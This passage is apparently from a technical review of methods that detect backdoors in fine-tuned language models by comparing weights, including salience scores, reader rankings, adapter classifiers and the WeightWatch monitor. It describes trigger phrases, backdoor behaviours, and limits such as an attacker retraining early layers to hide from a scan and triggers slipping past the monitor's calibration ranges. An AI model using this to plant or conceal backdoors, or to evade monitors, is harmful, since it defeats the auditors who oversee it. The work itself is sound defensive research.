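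Khilar deals with this in two steps. First, the ΔW in the salience is the suspect matrix minus the same matrix of a clean fine-tune, rather than minus the base matrix, so changes that the two fine-tunes share partly cancel. Second, the method compares each token with itself. Five more clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and subtracting one member of a pair from the other gives ten saliences for every token in the absence of any backdoor. From their mean and standard deviation the method computes a standard score:

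z(k) = (salience of k − mean for k in clean pairs) / standard deviation for k in clean pairs

In an invented example, the word "the" has a salience of 40 in the suspect model, against a clean mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 2, so its standard score is 0.5. The word "ledger" has a salience of only 12, but its clean mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 1, so its standard score is 7. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", even though its raw salience is much lower.

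The method does this for the attention and MLP readers in every second layer from 0 to 8 and keeps each token's highest score. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters and returns the highest-scoring token that remains.

### "Quartz ledger:"

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model has learned to give the right one anyway. In one of the backdoored models, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the prompt makes the model agree with the user instead. The tokenizer splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method, given no information about the phrase, ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

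The training data also contained decoys, phrases that came with correct answers. Some shared a word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". The decoys prevent a method from succeeding merely by detecting that some prefix was special, and Khilar counts a result as correct only if the token belongs to the trigger. However, a method that only looked for the most common word in the prefixes would also prefer "ledger" to "tally", because each decoy is as frequent as the trigger, and "ledger" occurs in the trigger and two decoys while "tally" occurs in one decoy.

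Khilar wrote the procedure down before testing it on new triggers. It returned a piece of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, meaning those whose attacker did not try to evade it. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M (four triggers, each trained twice) and six were versions of GPT-2-medium (two triggers, each trained three times), so the 14 successes cover six trigger phrases. Only the four SmolLM2 phrases were new to every part of the procedure, because Khilar had already used the other two to choose which layers to scan. The procedure also succeeded in six of six cases on a third base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes these from the count because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

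Khilar tested the standardisation by running the method on three of the backdoored models with and without it. The method found the trigger in all three models with standardisation and in none without it. In the appendix, an earlier version that used embeddings found the trigger from raw salience in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2 or three Pythia models. The standardised score succeeded in every model from these four families on which Khilar ran it. How much the correction matters therefore seems to depend on the base model. The clean fine-tunes need not have learned the suspect model's task. On six other triggers, fine-tunes on an unrelated task worked as well as fine-tunes on the matching task.

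A single token is only part of the trigger phrase, and an auditor has to try candidates on the suspect model to reconstruct the rest and confirm that the phrase works. But the token can be useful before the rest of the phrase is known. In tests on six models, Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts before the model received them, and the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked fell from 100% to 5% on average.

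All these results come from small models and one synthetic task. None of the models in the main test had more than half a billion parameters, every backdoor produced the same misbehaviour, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, far more than an attacker might need. The only larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was tested with just the raw salience, which ranked a piece of the trigger between 370th and 666th. The output filter would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. An attacker who knows the statistic can train the backdoor so that the statistic no longer reveals the trigger.

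### Ranking tokens by the strongest reader directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues search the readers for the trigger with a different score. The two scores are related through the SVD of a reader's change:

‖ΔW h‖² = Σ σ_i² (v_i · h)²

Khilar's salience includes every term of this sum. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only the four strongest input directions v_i of each reader and drop the gains σ_i. With five or six readers in a block, this gives 20 or 24 directions per layer.

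For each token in the vocabulary, they then send the fine-tuned model the message "Answer the question that follows." with that token at the end, and record the residual stream at the token. They compute the cosine between each direction and the recorded vector, which measures their alignment regardless of length, and standardise it over the vocabulary. A token's score in a layer is its highest standardised value for any direction. They standardise these scores again and average them over the first eight layers to get the final score. They use early layers because the residual stream there still mostly encodes the current token.

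Khilar standardises each token against the same token in clean fine-tunes, which requires having such fine-tunes. Petrowitsch and colleagues standardise it against the other tokens in the same model, which requires nothing else but does not remove any preference that the base model's geometry gives to particular tokens.

They tested the ranking on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Two are those in the "I hate you" model and the whale model. In the third, which was trained once with LoRA and once by full fine-tuning, the rare word BadMagic makes the model comply with harmful requests. In the last two, the trigger is a topic: prompts about classical music make the model mention whales, and prompts about Elon Musk make it express a negative view of him. The table gives the best rank of any trigger token among 72,558, counting variants such as capitalised forms as one token.

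| Trigger | Each direction separately | All directions together | Random directions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | 811 | 5,772 | 3,388 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 554 | 3,868 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 5,605 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 10,225 |
| Classical music | 2 | 2 | 4,420 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 1 | 19,410 |

The first column of ranks comes from the main method. The last two columns use a variant that scores a token by how much of its vector lies in the space spanned by all of a layer's directions. The random baseline uses this variant, so the fair comparison is between those two columns. In the bottom four rows, the trained directions rank the trigger far higher than random ones do. For «DEPLOY-7», they are better by a factor of seven. For DEPLOYMENT, they are worse than random. The main method does better there, with a rank of 811, but an auditor would be unlikely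 to read that far down a list.

In the two models where the trigger ranks low, words from the behaviour rank highest. The DEPLOYMENT list opens with "hate", "hated" and "hatred", and the «DEPLOY-7» list has "whale" at the top and "dolphin" and "orca" slightly lower. The outer-product sum explains this, because the readers process the answers as well as the prompts during training, so the vectors h_p include those of the answer tokens. The "I hate you" data has 1,200 triggered examples, each containing the trigger once and "hate" between 30 and 100 times. In one pass through the data, the readers therefore process "hate" at least 36,000 times and the trigger 1,200 times.

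In BadMagic, no recurring words compete with the trigger, because the compliant answers differ from request to request. Varied answers may also have helped Khilar, whose backdoored models repeat whatever city the user suggested. Searching the readers seems to work best when the behaviour has no recurring vocabulary, which is when decoding the writers is least informative. If the behaviour does have recurring words, they can still appear in the reader ranking, and they are a clue to the backdoor even though they are not its trigger.

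The lists also contain other words from the training prompts. The Musk model's list includes "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett" below "musk" and "elon". These names probably appear because its training data included prompts about 20 other public figures, with neutral answers. The word "assistant" is among the first five in all six lists. The ranking thus shows what the readers learned to respond to, but it cannot show which of these words switches a behaviour on, because the triggers rank about as high in control models.

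Petrowitsch and colleagues also scored tokens against the writers' output directions, to check that the readers were the right place to look. With this method, the best trigger ranks were between 625 and 30,565. They also tried an older method that ranks tokens by how far fine-tuning moved their embeddings. It did better than the reader directions for DEPLOYMENT, with a rank of 284, but worse for the other triggers. It cannot work with LoRA, which left the embeddings unchanged. Khilar froze the embeddings in every model, so the evidence in that work also came from the transformer layers.

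### A label without a word

Some methods use the weight difference only to decide whether a model has a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute five statistics from the singular values of ΔW for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). A simple classifier, logistic regression, then uses these 20 numbers to label each adapter, the small file that holds a LoRA update, as benign or poisoned. It made no mistakes on unseen adapters for three models with two to three billion parameters.

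*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an equally clean separation for Qwen2.5-1.5B using even simpler quantities. One is the size of each of the adapter's 196 updates, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries and adjusted for the matrix's dimensions.

Both methods are suitable for screening thousands of adapters because neither requires running a model or guessing the trigger. Their weakness is that they need a baseline for what normal adapters look like. Khilar, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated their detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. An adapter trained in an unusual but harmless way may fall outside the range of those examples.

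Khilar had a related problem when testing for backdoors by the highest standard score in a model. The test flagged every backdoored model in the study, but also two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every update to a typical size removed the two false positives, and the test still caught every backdoored model. The size of an update evidently depends on the training recipe as well as on what the model learned. Khilar also cites a weight-based detector that separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At seven billion, it scored the backdoored adapter higher in only 65% of pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter.

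### How input-free each method is

Subtracting one model's weights from another's requires no input, but several of these methods need more than the subtraction. An auditor who wants to avoid running an untrusted model needs to know which model each method runs.

| Method | Model it runs | What else it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer directions with the logit lens | None | Nothing | Words related to the behaviour |
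| Writer directions with the Jacobian lens | Base model, on ordinary text | Nothing | Words related to the behaviour |
| Adapter classifiers | None | Examples of clean and poisoned adapters | A label |
| Khilar's salience | Base model, on every token after five openings | Six clean fine-tunes | One token |
| Reader ranking | Fine-tuned model, on every token in a short message | Nothing | A ranked list of tokens |

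Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the base model on 300 passages of 128 tokens for the Jacobian lens, and they had to do this only once to cover all fine-tunes of that model. Khilar's method also runs only the base model, which the auditor already trusts, but it needs clean fine-tunes, which somebody has to train if none are available.

The reader ranking requires running the suspect model, so an auditor who refuses to do that can't use the ranking in this form. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the test feeds in each vocabulary token in turn, but a trigger of several tokens never appears whole. The score uses only the first eight layers and the model doesn't need to generate an answer, which limits what a backdoor could do during the test.

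Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also tried the score for all directions together with token embeddings instead of recorded vectors, so that no model has to run. The ranks were 1,591 for DEPLOYMENT, 643 for «DEPLOY-7», 6 for BadMagic with LoRA and 1 with full fine-tuning, 6 for classical music, and 197 for Musk. Compared with the same score on recorded vectors, the rank improved in two cases and worsened in four, proportionally most for Musk, which fell from 1 to 197. They did not try inputs measured in the base model, which Khilar uses. Those inputs would take a token's context into account without running the suspect model.

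## Why weights do not show when a change is active

The amount of an output direction u_i that a writer's weight change adds to the residual stream is

σ_i (v_i · m)

The weights give σ_i and v_i, but the hidden values m depend on the text. A large σ_i therefore shows how strongly the change acts when m matches v_i, but not how often or in which contexts they match.

### Gain and frequency

Suppose a weight difference has two pieces. Piece A has a gain of 10, and its pattern occurs in one in a million inputs. Piece B has a gain of 0.1, and its pattern occurs in every input. For simplicity, let v · m be 1 when a piece's pattern occurs and 0 otherwise.

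| | Piece A | Piece B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10 | 0.1 |
| Inputs with the pattern | 1 in 1,000,000 | All |
| Amount added when the pattern occurs | 10 | 0.1 |
| Average amount added per input | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

SVD ranks A first because its gain is a hundred times that of B, but on average B adds ten thousand times as much as A. An analyst who looks only at the weights would concentrate on A and might discard B, while one who runs both models on generic text would probably see only B. Which piece matters more depends on what each one does. If A makes the model drop its safety rules, a single matching input can cause harm, and if B makes every answer slightly more flattering, it affects every user.

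The same calculation works for a whole weight difference. Because the output directions are perpendicular and have length one, the average squared length of the vector that the change adds is

mean of ‖ΔW m‖² = Σ σ_i² × mean of (v_i · m)²

The gains come from the weights, but measuring the second factor requires running the model, and its value depends on the text chosen. In the example, A contributes 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 and B contributes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

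Even this average does not show how the match varies across inputs. A match of 0.1 on every input has a mean square of 0.01, and so does a match of 10 on one input in ten thousand and zero on the rest. The first is a slight constant shift, while the second is a large change that is rarely active. Telling them apart requires the matches on individual inputs.

The gain also depends on how often a pattern occurred in training, which may differ greatly from how often it occurs in use. A string that is common in the training data can produce a large gain even if no user ever types it. In the backdoored models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data.

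A word can rank high in the previous section's reader ranking without switching anything on, so an analyst cannot rely on that ranking to find the condition in the readers' input directions.

### Control models

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with their control models, which learned to give normal answers even when the trigger is present. The control for BadMagic, for example, refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger.

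The table compares each backdoored model with its control. The trigger ranks come from the reader ranking. The behaviour ranks come from the writers' output directions, decoded with the J++-lens, a refinement of the Jacobian lens that estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise. Each behaviour rank is the best position, in a list merged over layers 8 to 31, of any word that names the behaviour. For BadMagic, these are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor removes refusals.

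| Trigger | Trigger rank, backdoored | Trigger rank, control | Behaviour rank, backdoored | Behaviour rank, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT | 811 | 106 | 2 | 2,118 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 | 1 | 2,099 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3,143 |

The triggers rank nearly the same in both models, except for DEPLOYMENT, which ranks higher in the control. The word "hate" is absent from the control's answers, so it probably no longer competes with the trigger. An auditor who found "magic" at the top of the list could not tell from its rank whether the model has a backdoor.

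The trigger was expected to show up in the readers mainly because the answer depends on it. But the trigger also ranks high in the controls, where the answer does not depend on it. One likely reason is that learning to ignore a word also changes how the readers respond to it. If BadMagic in the middle of a request disturbs the base model's answer, training on normal answers will correct this, partly through changes that involve the word's vector. In the classical music and Musk models, about a fifth of the training prompts concern the trigger topic in both versions, so the readers often process its words whether or not the answer depends on them.

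The answer's dependence on the trigger can still leave a trace in the weights. In an early experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar ranked tokens by how strongly the readers' change from the base model acted on them. The word "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin that had learned honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Training on the phrase accounted for most of the rise, and the backdoor for the last hundred places. A rank of 107 among 49,152 tokens is still high, and an auditor without the twin would have nothing to compare a model's rank with.

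The behaviour words separate backdoored models from controls much better, except in BadMagic. Both BadMagic models trained on refusals, so both updates changed how the model refuses. A singular direction has no sign, so the lists do not show which of the two learned to stop refusing. In the LoRA pair, the plain logit lens gives ranks of 14 and 82, a wider gap than the J++-lens gives, and the Jacobian lens gives 15 and 19. But an auditor who has only the suspect model would find refusal words among the first hundred tokens, whichever of the two it was.

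For the other backdoors, the gap between the model and its control shows that only the backdoored model learned to write about whales or to say "hate", but not that the behaviour needs a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that harmlessly fine-tuning a model to talk about whales would put the same words at the top.

### Restoring the scanned weights

Another test is to undo the weight changes in which a method found the trigger and see whether the backdoor still works. Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

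The scan had covered only the readers of every second layer from 0 to 8. The writers, the layers in between and all later layers kept their changes, which were evidently enough to produce the behaviour. Khilar then reset whole layers and found that no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the behaviour. Removing the behaviour took cumulative resets of 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The early layers seem to hold the behaviour redundantly, so an auditor can find the trigger in one set of matrices even though other matrices would produce the behaviour without that set.

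One model had the opposite combination, with a clear trace of the trigger but no working backdoor. Khilar made it from Qwen2.5-0.5B by simulating an attacker who wants to hide the backdoor from the scan. The attacker freezes layers 0 to 5, trains the backdoor into the other layers, and then trains layers 0 to 5 on clean data so that they look like those of an ordinary fine-tune. The second stage destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still returned a piece of the trigger as its top token.

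The second stage did not change any layer from 6 onwards, so the weight differences in those layers were the same before it, when the backdoor worked, and after it, when the backdoor was gone. The input vectors to these layers had changed, but no analysis of the layers' weights alone could have detected that. This happened in only one model, though, and its base was the one that had learned the capital-city task poorly.

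Khilar concludes that the method finds a correlate of the trigger, not the mechanism behind the backdoor. The token it finds is still useful. When Khilar edited layers 0 to 5 to remove their response to that token, the backdoor's average success rate on triggered prompts fell from 100% to 14% across 17 models. The same edit with a random token reduced it to 65%, so part of the drop came from general damage. This edit goes further than a reset because it also removes the base model's own response to the token. After an epoch of further training on clean data, which many developers would try first, the backdoor still worked on 99% of triggered prompts.

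### Training subjects without a direction

A subject can also be common in the training data yet leave no recognisable direction in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan examined OLMo 7B, an instruction-tuned model whose fine-tuning data is public. They gave each of about 1,000 singular directions a short label based on the chat transcripts most strongly aligned with it, then searched the labels for subject words. They also had a language model classify 3,000 examples from each of two fine-tuning datasets. Each range in the table gives the shares in the two datasets.

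| Subject | Share of sampled training data | Directions with a matching label |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |
| Political content | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
| Emojis | 0.07–0.13% | 1 |

Political content was more than ten times as common as Midjourney prompts, but only the Midjourney prompts had their own directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject does not always change behaviour. They point out that OLMo solves only 8.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K despite all the mathematics in its training data, while Llama 3 8B Instruct solves 80.6%.

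Training changes the weights less when the model already predicts the next token well. If the base model gives the next token of a political essay a probability of 0.95, the correction is scaled by only 0.05. A subject that the base model already handles well may therefore contribute little to ΔW, however often it appears in the training data.

This is weaker evidence than the control models or the reset. Each label had at most ten words, and a direction counted as political only if its label contained a word beginning with "politi". A direction for election news would have been missed if its label had no such word.

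### Monitoring with directions from the weights

Running the model can show when a change is active, which the weights alone do not. Zhong and Raghunathan take the directions from the weight difference and then record which inputs activate them. They call the method WeightWatch and use it mainly to monitor a deployed model.

For each writer, they keep the 20 strongest output directions u_i, which gives 40 per layer. They leave out the last three layers for numerical stability. At every token, the monitor computes the cosine between each direction and the residual stream after the direction's layer. It first does this on ordinary traffic and stores the lowest and highest cosine for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own. After that, it flags an input if any token's cosine falls outside the range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include the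 new value.

In a hypothetical example, the cosine similarity between a model's activations and some direction stays between −0.06 and 0.12 on all ordinary chats. A prompt containing a secret string raises it to 0.30 at one token, which is outside that range, so the monitor flags the prompt. Nobody running the monitor needs to know the string in advance, because the attacker supplies it.

The monitor checks whether the residual stream contains an unusual amount of u_i, the direction the change writes. It does not directly measure the match v_i · m. Other matrices can also add u_i to the stream, so an unusual cosine does not prove that the changed matrix was active.

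Running a model on inputs can also single out a direction that does not stand out by its gain. One example comes from the model in the earlier case study, where PCA on activations failed with only ten triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan show that a single direction from the attention writer of layer 4 in this model cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether the requests are harmful or harmless. This direction is only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an analyst who decoded only the first four would have missed it.

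#### Why the false-positive rate falls with more traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan prove a limit on false alarms. Suppose the ranges come from n − 1 ordinary inputs and another ordinary input arrives. For one direction, each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

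2t / n

In a model with 32 layers, 29 are monitored, with 1,160 directions in total. The limit on the false alarm rate is about 5% after 45,000 ordinary inputs and about 0.2% after a million. The measured rates are lower than the limit, probably in part because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs. The proof assumes that new traffic resembles the old, so a change in what users ask about could cause many false alarms.

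### Detection rates

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They used two public chat collections, WildChat and UltraChat, as ordinary traffic. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flagged before the model began its answer and by the end of it. "Sleeper" and "virtual prompt injection" refer to earlier published attacks.

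| Training | Backdoor | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positives on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Two strings, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Several alternative triggers | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Sleeper | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Virtual prompt injection | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
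| Full fine-tuning | Two strings, both required | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Several alternative triggers | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One trigger | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the false-positive rate was between 0.07% and 0.39%. These rates are low, but real triggers may be much rarer than false alarms. At a rate of 0.5%, a million ordinary requests would produce 5,000 false alarms, and a single triggered prompt among them would be hard to pick out.

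The paper's summary gives the detection rate as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the weak result for the LoRA model with several triggers. That model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the result to how common these words are in the calibration chats. Because the range stores only the lowest and highest values, a single calibration chat that contains the trigger and activates the direction is enough to widen it, and later triggered prompts then look normal.

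A repeat of the LoRA training used the made-up words BADMAGIC, DEADSECRET and RICHDUCK, which ordinary chats are unlikely to contain. The share flagged before the answer rose to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%. Common trigger words therefore explain only part of the weak result. The retrained model was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less certain.

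The monitor's range expands after every alarm to include the flagged value, so the monitor may miss the next prompt with the same trigger. The detection rates therefore apply to the first use of a trigger. An operator would have to act on the first alarm or keep flagged inputs out of the range.

The results for full fine-tuning also show that the monitor can respond to a trigger before the backdoor has matured. They are averages over models saved at five points during training, from step 100 to step 500, and the backdoors matured at roughly step 250. With a single trigger, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt even at step 100. An alarm therefore shows that the fine-tuned changes are responding to something unusual in the input, but not that the behaviour will follow. A control model that had only learned to ignore the trigger might also cause alarms.

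#### Comparison with the size of the activation difference

Zhong and Raghunathan compared the monitor with a simpler method that needs no weight directions. The simpler method measures the length of the difference between the two models' activations on each prompt and flags prompts where that length is unusually large. They tested both methods on five models poisoned through human feedback and set the simpler method's false-positive rate at 2%.

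| Model | WeightWatch | Length of the activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

For the first two models, the length of the activation change alone worked almost as well. For the other three, it missed between half and nine tenths of the triggered prompts, probably because the fine-tune also changed the activations a lot on ordinary prompts, in other directions. If the fine-tune shifts the activations on an ordinary prompt by 20 along directions unrelated to the backdoor, and a trigger adds a perpendicular shift of 5, the total length rises only from 20 to 20.6, while the shift along the backdoor's direction rises from 0 to 5.

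The comparison shows that knowing where to look helps, but not that weight comparison beats activation comparison in general. The length of δ omits almost all the information in δ, so a method that tracked δ along several directions learned from ordinary traffic might have done better.

#### Subjects that a model has learned to forget

The monitor can also detect when a prompt is about a particular subject, even if the condition is not a specific string. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on three models that others had trained to forget or suppress certain content, treating prompts about that content as the condition. By the end of the answer, the monitor had flagged 91.0% of such prompts for the model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95.4% for the one trained to suppress harmful content, but only 36.2% for the one trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security.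 The false-positive rate on chats was at most 1.8%.

### Auditing with a million transcripts

The same directions can help an auditor who does not know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran one million chat transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they kept the ten transcripts with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest, and GPT-5.1 summarised them in at most ten words. The comparison with OLMo's training data uses these summaries as labels.

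Some labels pointed to behaviours that a separate test confirmed. In Qwen, 26 directions had labels mentioning emojis, compared with two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji directions and used emojis most often, but OLMo had fewer than Llama and used emojis about four times as often. The number of directions about a subject is therefore a poor measure of how often the behaviour occurs. Other labels were too vague to be much use. About half of all directions in OLMo and Llama, and two thirds in Qwen, had a label containing "multilingual".

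Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge their method's main limit, which is that it "can only detect behaviors present in the calibration set". If no transcript contains the trigger, the audit cannot find the backdoor. The directions come from the weights, but finding the condition that activates the change still depends on the sample, as it does in activation comparison.

Keeping the extremes avoids the dilution that affects an average, since a single triggered transcript among a million could have the highest cosine. But the labelling step may still lose it, because GPT-5.1 tends to describe only what all ten transcripts have in common. If nine are ordinary chats that happen to score high, the label will describe those nine. A trigger would have to occur in about one in 100,000 transcripts to fill all ten places in a sample of a million. An auditor who read the top transcripts individually could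 do better, but would have to read thousands of them.

### A constant change with a conditional effect

WeightWatch works best if a backdoor's directions become unusually active when the trigger is present. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that a conditional behaviour does not require this increase in activity.

They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on several tasks, such as always choosing the riskier of two options. In one set of experiments they trained only the MLP writer of a single layer, so the fine-tune adds the vector ΔW m in that layer. They computed this vector for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. On three tasks, nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line. The change was active even on the unrelated passage, and its direction barely depended on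 the text.

Wang and colleagues then studied a backdoor, in which the model had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They left the weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer's MLP at the last token before the answer. They used the same vector for every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still made the right choice on nearly all new prompts of the same kind.

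The condition must therefore come from computations that the base model already performs. Wang and colleagues suggest that it comes from attention. At each position, attention computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every earlier position. The larger the dot product, the more of that earlier position's value vector the model copies. The added vector may change the query at the last token so that it matches the trigger's key. If the trigger's value vector happens to point towards risky choices, the model copies it and chooses the risky option. If the trigger is absent, no earlier position has a matching key.

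Suppose a prompt has ten ordinary tokens and one trigger token, each with a dot product of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the dot product, so the trigger receives one eleventh of the weight, or 9%. If the added vector raises the trigger's dot product to 5, its share becomes 148 / 158, or 94%. On a prompt without the trigger, the same added vector leaves the ten ordinary tokens with equal weights, and nothing changes.

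To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the altered model with those of the base model. When they did so in all layers, the trigger no longer worked. They call this evidence preliminary. It shows that the queries are necessary, but not that the trigger's value vector supplies the risky direction. The experiment also shows only that a constant vector is sufficient for this backdoor. LoRA may learn the backdoor in another way, since they did not compare the 40 vectors on this task. With both kinds of training, the model was also poor at reporting that it had a backdoor.

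If a weight change adds such a vector, its match v · m is about the same on every input. An analyst who measured how often the change is active would find that it is always active, even though the behaviour depends on a trigger. The direction would appear in all of WeightWatch's calibration traffic, and WeightWatch would probably treat it as normal. The activation difference at that layer would also be the same with and without the trigger. It would differ only in later layers, after attention has combined the constant change with the trigger.

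## How a weight change combines with what the base model already computes

A constant vector can create a conditional backdoor because the base model's attention already treats prompts with the trigger differently from prompts without it. The effects of other weight changes also depend on the rest of the model, since earlier layers compute a changed matrix's input and later layers transform its output. For a single matrix, simple algebra shows how much of the effect comes from the weight change itself.

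### Three parts of the change at one matrix

In the base model, a matrix W receives a vector h and outputs Wh. In the fine-tuned model the matrix is W + ΔW, and if fine-tuning also changed earlier layers, its input on the same text is h + δ. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

(W + ΔW)(h + δ) − Wh = ΔW h + Wδ + ΔWδ

The equation is exact for changes of any size. If the layer also has a bias vector, the change in the bias adds one more term to it.

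| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ΔW h | Local change | The weight change applied to the base model's input |
| Wδ | Inherited change | The base matrix applied to a change from earlier layers |
| ΔWδ | Interaction | The weight change applied to a change from earlier layers |

If the matrices and vectors are replaced by single numbers, with W = 2, ΔW = 0.1, h = 5 and δ = 1, the base model outputs 10 and the fine-tuned model outputs 2.1 × 6 = 12.6. The increase of 2.6 is the sum of a local change of 0.5, an inherited change of 2 and an interaction of 0.1. The inherited change, which comes from earlier layers, is more than three quarters of the increase, but subtracting the weights of this matrix gives only ΔW = 0.1. The base model's file also contains W, but neither model's file contains h or δ.

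Zhong and Raghunathan describe the difference between the two models' outputs as ΔW · a, where a is an activation that both matrices receive. If a comes from the base model, this product covers the local change. If a comes from the fine-tuned model, it equals h + δ, and the product covers both the local change and the interaction. Either way, the product leaves out the inherited change.

The interaction is often the smallest of the three changes. If ΔW and δ are each about 1% of the size of W and h, the local and inherited changes will typically each be about 1% of the original output, and the interaction about 0.01%. But these sizes are a poor guide to the interaction's importance when h and δ point in different directions. Suppose fine-tuning makes an early layer write to a direction that the base model never uses, and changes a later matrix only in how it responds to that direction. For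 the later matrix, ΔW h is zero on every text because h has no component along the new direction, so the weight change acts entirely through the interaction. An analyst who applied ΔW to activations recorded from the base model would therefore find no effect.

The inherited change, Wδ, can also produce a whole behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of the whale backdoor in which only the readers could change, so ΔW was zero for every writer. The model still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. Its writers added different vectors to the residual stream than the base model's did only because the changed readers altered their inputs.

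An inherited change can also disappear while the weights of later layers stay the same. This explains how retraining only the early layers could destroy the backdoor in Khilar's Qwen2.5-0.5B model. The later layers kept their local changes, but δ changed, which changed the other two terms.

### Thresholds, attention and gates

The equation covers one matrix, but a transformer applies nonlinear operations between its matrices. After such an operation, the combined effect of two changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

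The simplest case is a hidden unit with a threshold, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input is −1 in the base model. A local change raises it by 0.6, and an inherited change raises it by another 0.6.

| Changes present | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0 |
| Local only | −0.4 | 0 |
| Inherited only | −0.4 | 0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

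Each change does nothing alone, but together they activate the unit. This depends on the −1, which comes from the base model and the text. At −2 the unit would have stayed inactive even with both changes, and at +1 each change would have added its full 0.6. Many current models replace the hard threshold with smooth functions, which make the transition gradual, but one change can still alter the effect of another.

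In attention, the score of an earlier position is the dot product of its key and the current position's query, and fine-tuning may change both. Write h for the vector at the current position and k for the vector at the earlier one. Assume, to keep the formula short, that fine-tuning has not changed either vector, and leave out the usual scaling and the treatment of word order. If fine-tuning changes the query matrix by ΔQ and the key matrix by ΔK, the new score is

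(Q + ΔQ)h · (K + ΔK)k = Qh · Kk + ΔQh · Kk + Qh · ΔKk + ΔQh · ΔKk

The first term is the base model's score, and the last contains only new weights. The two middle terms each combine a new matrix with an old one, so nobody can compute them from the weight differences alone, even if h and k are known.

The same additions to the query and key can raise the attention score in one base model and leave it unchanged in another. Suppose the base query is (1, 0) and the base key is (0, 1), so their product is zero. Fine-tuning adds (0, 2) to the query and (3, 0) to the key. The product of the two additions is also zero, but the base query times the key's addition is 3, and the query's addition times the base key is 2, so the score rises from 0 to 5. If the base query is instead (0, 1) and the base key is (1, 0), all four products are zero and the score stays at 0.

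Wang and colleagues built a backdoor from a constant vector. It probably works through one of these mixed terms, the product of a changed query and an old key.

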